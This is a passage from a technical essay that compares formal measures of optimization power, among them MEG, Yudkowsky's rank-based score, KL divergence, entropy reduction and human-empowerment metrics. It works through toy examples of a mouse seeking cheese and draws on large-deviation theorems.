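For 100 trials, MEG totals 27.8 bits, 2.9 fewer than the record's score. The gap grows only about as fast as half the logarithm of the number of trials, so the gap per trial shrinks toward zero.

The limit comes from Cramér's theorem, a standard result about averages that stray far from their mean. Suppose we draw $n$ independent utilities from the default. The probability that their average is at least $x$, where $x$ is above the default's mean, shrinks roughly like $e^{-nI(x)}$, where

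$$I(x) = \max_\beta \big\{ \beta x - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{default}}\big[e^{\beta u}\big] \big\}.$$

This has the same form as MEG, with a different function in place of Λ. For the mouse, both functions equal $\ln \frac{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}{2}$, so Yudkowsky's score per trial converges to MEG.

In general, the functions match when each action has only one possible result and every situation offers the same range of utilities. If chance plays a role, the function in Cramér's theorem is at least as large as Λ, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The limit of Yudkowsky's score is then at most MEG. Good results are less rare in such an environment because a default agent can get them through luck as well as by happening to choose the right actions.

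The mouse that must take two correct steps succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random steps. The divergence between these two success rates is 0.487 bits, which matches the MEG that soft value iteration gave for this mouse.

Sanov's theorem explains why a rank-based score should turn into a divergence. In the geometric description in TU Berlin's *Sanov's Theorem and Large Deviations*, the probability that observed frequencies land in a set shrinks at a rate determined by the member of the set closest to the true distribution. For example, if the true distribution is a fair coin and the set is "at least 80% successes", the closest member is 80%.

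Nobody appears to have published this limit for MEG, but there are similar results for language models. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects by rank, as Yudkowsky's score does, and the best policy under a limit on KL divergence has the same exponential form as MEG's policies. Yang and colleagues proved that these two methods become equivalent for long texts if the words are independent and each contributes its own reward. To see a similar effect with the mouse, suppose we generate 235 million records of 100 coin tosses each. That is about $2^{27.8}$ records, and the exponent equals the mouse's MEG in bits over 100 trials. The best record typically has 78 heads, close to the mouse's 80 successes.

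Their assumptions exclude a fair coin, because all symbols must have different probabilities. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) covers this case and also allows each symbol to depend on the one before. It shows that the probability of a high average reward still falls exponentially with sequence length, at a rate equal to the smallest divergence per step from the default process among processes that achieve this average.

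Memory in the default can change the score a lot. Suppose the default mouse repeats its last result 90% of the time. It still succeeds in half of all trials, but a long series of trials with 80% successes is much less surprising, and the limit falls from 0.278 to 0.032 bits per trial.

The two methods rarely match exactly for single responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that they do so only if rewards under the base model follow one particular exponential-shaped distribution. With those same rewards but only 100 equally likely responses, the divergence between the methods for best-of-10 is about 0.000016 nats.

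Mroueh gives a bound for any finite number of samples when rewards are bounded, but it can be too loose to be useful. For best-of-16 with uniformly distributed rewards, the bound allows a divergence of about $10^{20}$ nats, while the actual value is 0.62 nats.

### A high score requires a large divergence

Limits over many trials don't tell us what a high score on one trial implies. Suppose an agent's expected optimization power is $m$ nats, with $m$ at least 1. Then its KL divergence from the default is at least

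$$m - 1 - \ln m.$$

The proof applies the identity from MEG to Yudkowsky's score:

1. Under the default, the score $S$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 if there are no ties. Ties can only make high scores rarer.
2. The identity, without its last term, gives $D(p \,\|\, \text{default}) \ge \lambda m - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{default}}[e^{\lambda S}]$ for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is at least $\lambda m + \ln(1-\lambda)$.
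3. Setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/m$ makes this as large as possible and gives the bound.

The inequality in step 2 is part of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Mroueh uses it to bound the reward achievable at a given divergence, and also reduces ranks to exponential variables, but does not use this reduction to bound Yudkowsky's score. If we treat the score as a reward, one of Mroueh's general bounds gives a slightly weaker result than the bound above. For a divergence of 10 nats, it limits the expected score to 15.5 nats, compared with 13.6. Best-of-60,000, which has that divergence, has an expected score of 11.6 nats.

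A simple way to get a high score is to condition on success by keeping only outcomes in the top fraction $q$ of the default. The divergence is then $-\ln q$ and the expected score is $1 - \ln q$, which are 6.91 and 7.91 nats for the top thousandth. The bound allows the same expected score with a divergence of only 4.84 nats.

A policy that reaches the bound gets very uneven results. Its outcomes fall in the default's top thousandth 42% of the time and in its top billionth 7% of the time. These occasional extreme results raise the average score while adding little divergence.

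There is no bound in the other direction, because an agent can move far from the default without improving anything. The bound is also uninformative for our mouse, whose score of 0.8 bits is only 0.55 nats.

For goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, we can compare the measures directly. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$ and the default with probability $p$, then in bits

$$\text{expected optimization power} - \text{KL divergence} = H(s) + (1-s)\log_2(1-p),$$

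where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the agent's success or failure and the divergence is between the two distributions over success and failure. If the agent succeeds at least as often as the default, the difference is never negative and never more than one bit. For the mouse it is 0.722 − 0.2 = 0.522 bits, however long we stare at the formulas.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using Yudkowsky's score in place of surprise to define analogues of entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence and mutual information. The "entropy" of a distribution would be its expected score with itself as the default. Without ties, this is 1 nat for every distribution, so it doesn't measure how spread out the distribution is. The matching divergence is then the expected score minus 1 nat. Good's approach to S-values already makes this correction for luck.

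### Four ways to break the agreement

**A mouse that avoids the cheese.** This mouse distinguishes measures that have a direction from those that don't. Multiplying its MEG by the sign of the change in expected utility gives −0.278 bits, the same as its score on Garrabrant's least-change measure. The scores match because, for losses, Garrabrant's formula puts the achieved distribution first in the divergence, which makes it the same divergence as MEG when there are two outcomes. With more outcomes, the scores can differ. For example, the agent that gets the worst or the best of three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, scores −0.020 bits on the least-change measure and −0.027 bits on signed MEG.

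Suppose the environment is noisy because a rat steals 90% of the cheese that the mouse finds. Our mouse now eats 8% of the time, and a coin-tossing mouse eats 5%.

| Measure, with eating as the goal | Our mouse | Coin-tossing mouse |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Mutual information between move and position | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| KL divergence between eating rates | 0.012 bits | 0 |
| Least-change measure | 0.010 bits | 0 |
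| Expected optimization power | 0.346 bits | 0.216 bits |
| Entropy removed | 0.598 bits | 0.714 bits |

MEG and mutual information score the mouse's behaviour, which the rat doesn't affect. The least-change measure and the KL divergence between eating rates score results, which the rat has made almost the same for both mice. To gather the same evidence of steering, an observer who sees only meals would need about 24 times as many trials as one who sees the moves. Entropy removed even ranks the coin-tossing mouse higher, because that mouse almost always goes hungry, which makes its result more predictable.

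Entropy reduction and divergence-based measures can disagree when the goal is a high-entropy distribution. Suppose a mouse goes left 90% of the time by habit, and a cat has learned to wait there. The mouse would be safest choosing left or right at random, with equal probability. If it learns to do so, its moves diverge from the old habit by 0.737 bits, and their divergence from the goal distribution falls from 0.531 bits to zero. But the entropy of its moves rises by the same 0.531 bits, so the change is a loss when measured by entropy reduction.

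MEG gives the new behaviour a score of zero because it is uniform. No choice of utilities for the two sides would change this, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average and can't be higher than that of the better side. Every measure that gets its goal from a utility function over single moves has this problem. We could assign utility to escaping the cat instead, but whether the mouse escapes depends on what the cat has learned about the mouse's policy, so we would have to model both animals.

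**Two buttons and a million worlds.** One button produces the best of a million possible worlds and the other produces an ordinary one. An agent presses the better button 80% of the time. Let the best world have utility 1 and all others 0. Its scores depend heavily on the default:

| Formula | Default: all worlds equally likely | Default: a random button press |
|---|---|---|
| Expected optimization power | 15.9 bits | 0.8 bits |
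| Smallest divergence from the default, as in MEG | 15.2 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Least-change measure | 2.32 bits | 0.322 bits |

MEG always uses a random button press as its baseline, so it gives 0.278 bits, while Yudkowsky's score with all worlds equally likely gives 15.9 bits. Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. When both formulas use the same one, they differ by only 0.7 bits for equally likely worlds and 0.5 bits for random presses. *Measuring Optimization Power* doesn't settle which baseline to use, since it requires only some measure over the outcomes.

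The least-change measure is a partial exception. Its formula does matter in the column where all worlds are equally likely. There the measure gives only 2.32 bits, because it depends mainly on how much rarer failures have become, not on how rare the target was. But with random presses as the default, it agrees with MEG to within 0.05 bits.

The random press seems the better default if we want to score the agent's choice. Most of the 15.9 bits come from having a button that produces the best world, so the credit for them goes to whoever built the button. If we want to score the agent and the buttons together, equally likely worlds may be reasonable, though this depends on how we list the worlds. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that we could add a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break in different ways. If we rank these below the world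 where the laws hold, anything that leaves physics alone gets a very high optimization score.

### Connections that nobody has proved

None of these results cover the simplicity-weighted scores. Switching between two simplicity priors changes a score by a limited number of bits, but there is no fixed limit on the change when switching between a simplicity prior and a uniform one. In a task with 100 situations and two actions in each, a uniform prior gives "always go left" a weight of $2^{-100}$, while a simplicity prior may give it one in a thousand.

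Cramér's theorem can't connect them either, because it assumes independent trials, and a policy drawn from a simplicity prior behaves consistently from one trial to the next. A program that sends the mouse toward the cheese 100 times need be no longer than one that does so once. With the four strategies used earlier, our mouse scores between 1 and 3 bits however many trials we watch. Its score per trial therefore falls toward zero as the number of trials grows, while its MEG per trial stays at 0.278 bits.

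Simplicity and entropy have one connection. If we draw outcomes from a computable distribution, their average Kolmogorov complexity equals the entropy, up to a constant that depends on the distribution. Apart from that constant, records of 100 coin tosses have an average complexity of about 100 bits, and records of our mouse's successes and failures about 72. This gives some support to a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who wants to define optimization as a reduction in the complexity of a system's state. That definition would need no default distribution, but the commenter was still working out the mathematics. Even if the definition works, it would extend the entropy-reduction measure and would not tell us how to compare Kosoy's prior over policies with a uniform one.

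Another gap is how to compare scores across goals. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined two identical agents that can take on any goal, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. The commenter asked whether they should score the same because they are the same agent, or differently because only one succeeds, and concluded that scores should be compared only under a single utility function. MEG can be computed for each goal separately, but there is no theorem for combining the results.

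Research on AI systems that preserve human power offers a partial answer by measuring how many goals an agent *could* achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes the probability of achieving each possible goal, applies an exponent, sums the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can achieve any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If the exponent is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, and a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them is worth 0 bits.

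Empowerment, a related quantity, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the states that follow. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proves that the power metric is at least as large as an entropy-regularized version of empowerment if each goal is a single outcome and the agent is fully rational. With an exponent of 1, the inequality holds for ordinary empowerment. Suppose we can tell our mouse which way to go, and it obeys 80% of the time. We can reach each side with probability 0.8, so our power is $\log_2 1.6 \approx 0.678$ bits, but our empowerment is only 0.278 bits.

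The 0.678 bits are also the mouse's Rényi divergence of order infinity. With an exponent of 1, the power metric is the order-infinity counterpart of channel capacity, so these two measures belong to a Rényi family. Both measure what an agent can do rather than what it is trying to do. An agent that could reach any of a million outcomes and chooses among them at random has 19.9 bits of power, but its MEG is zero for every goal.

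Dividing a score among several agents is also hard. Suppose cheese drops if at least one of two mice presses a lever, and each presses half the time by default. The default chance of cheese is 3/4, so if both mice always press, they score 0.415 bits together. Either mouse could have achieved this alone, so if we add the mice one at a time, the first gets all 0.415 bits and the second gets none.
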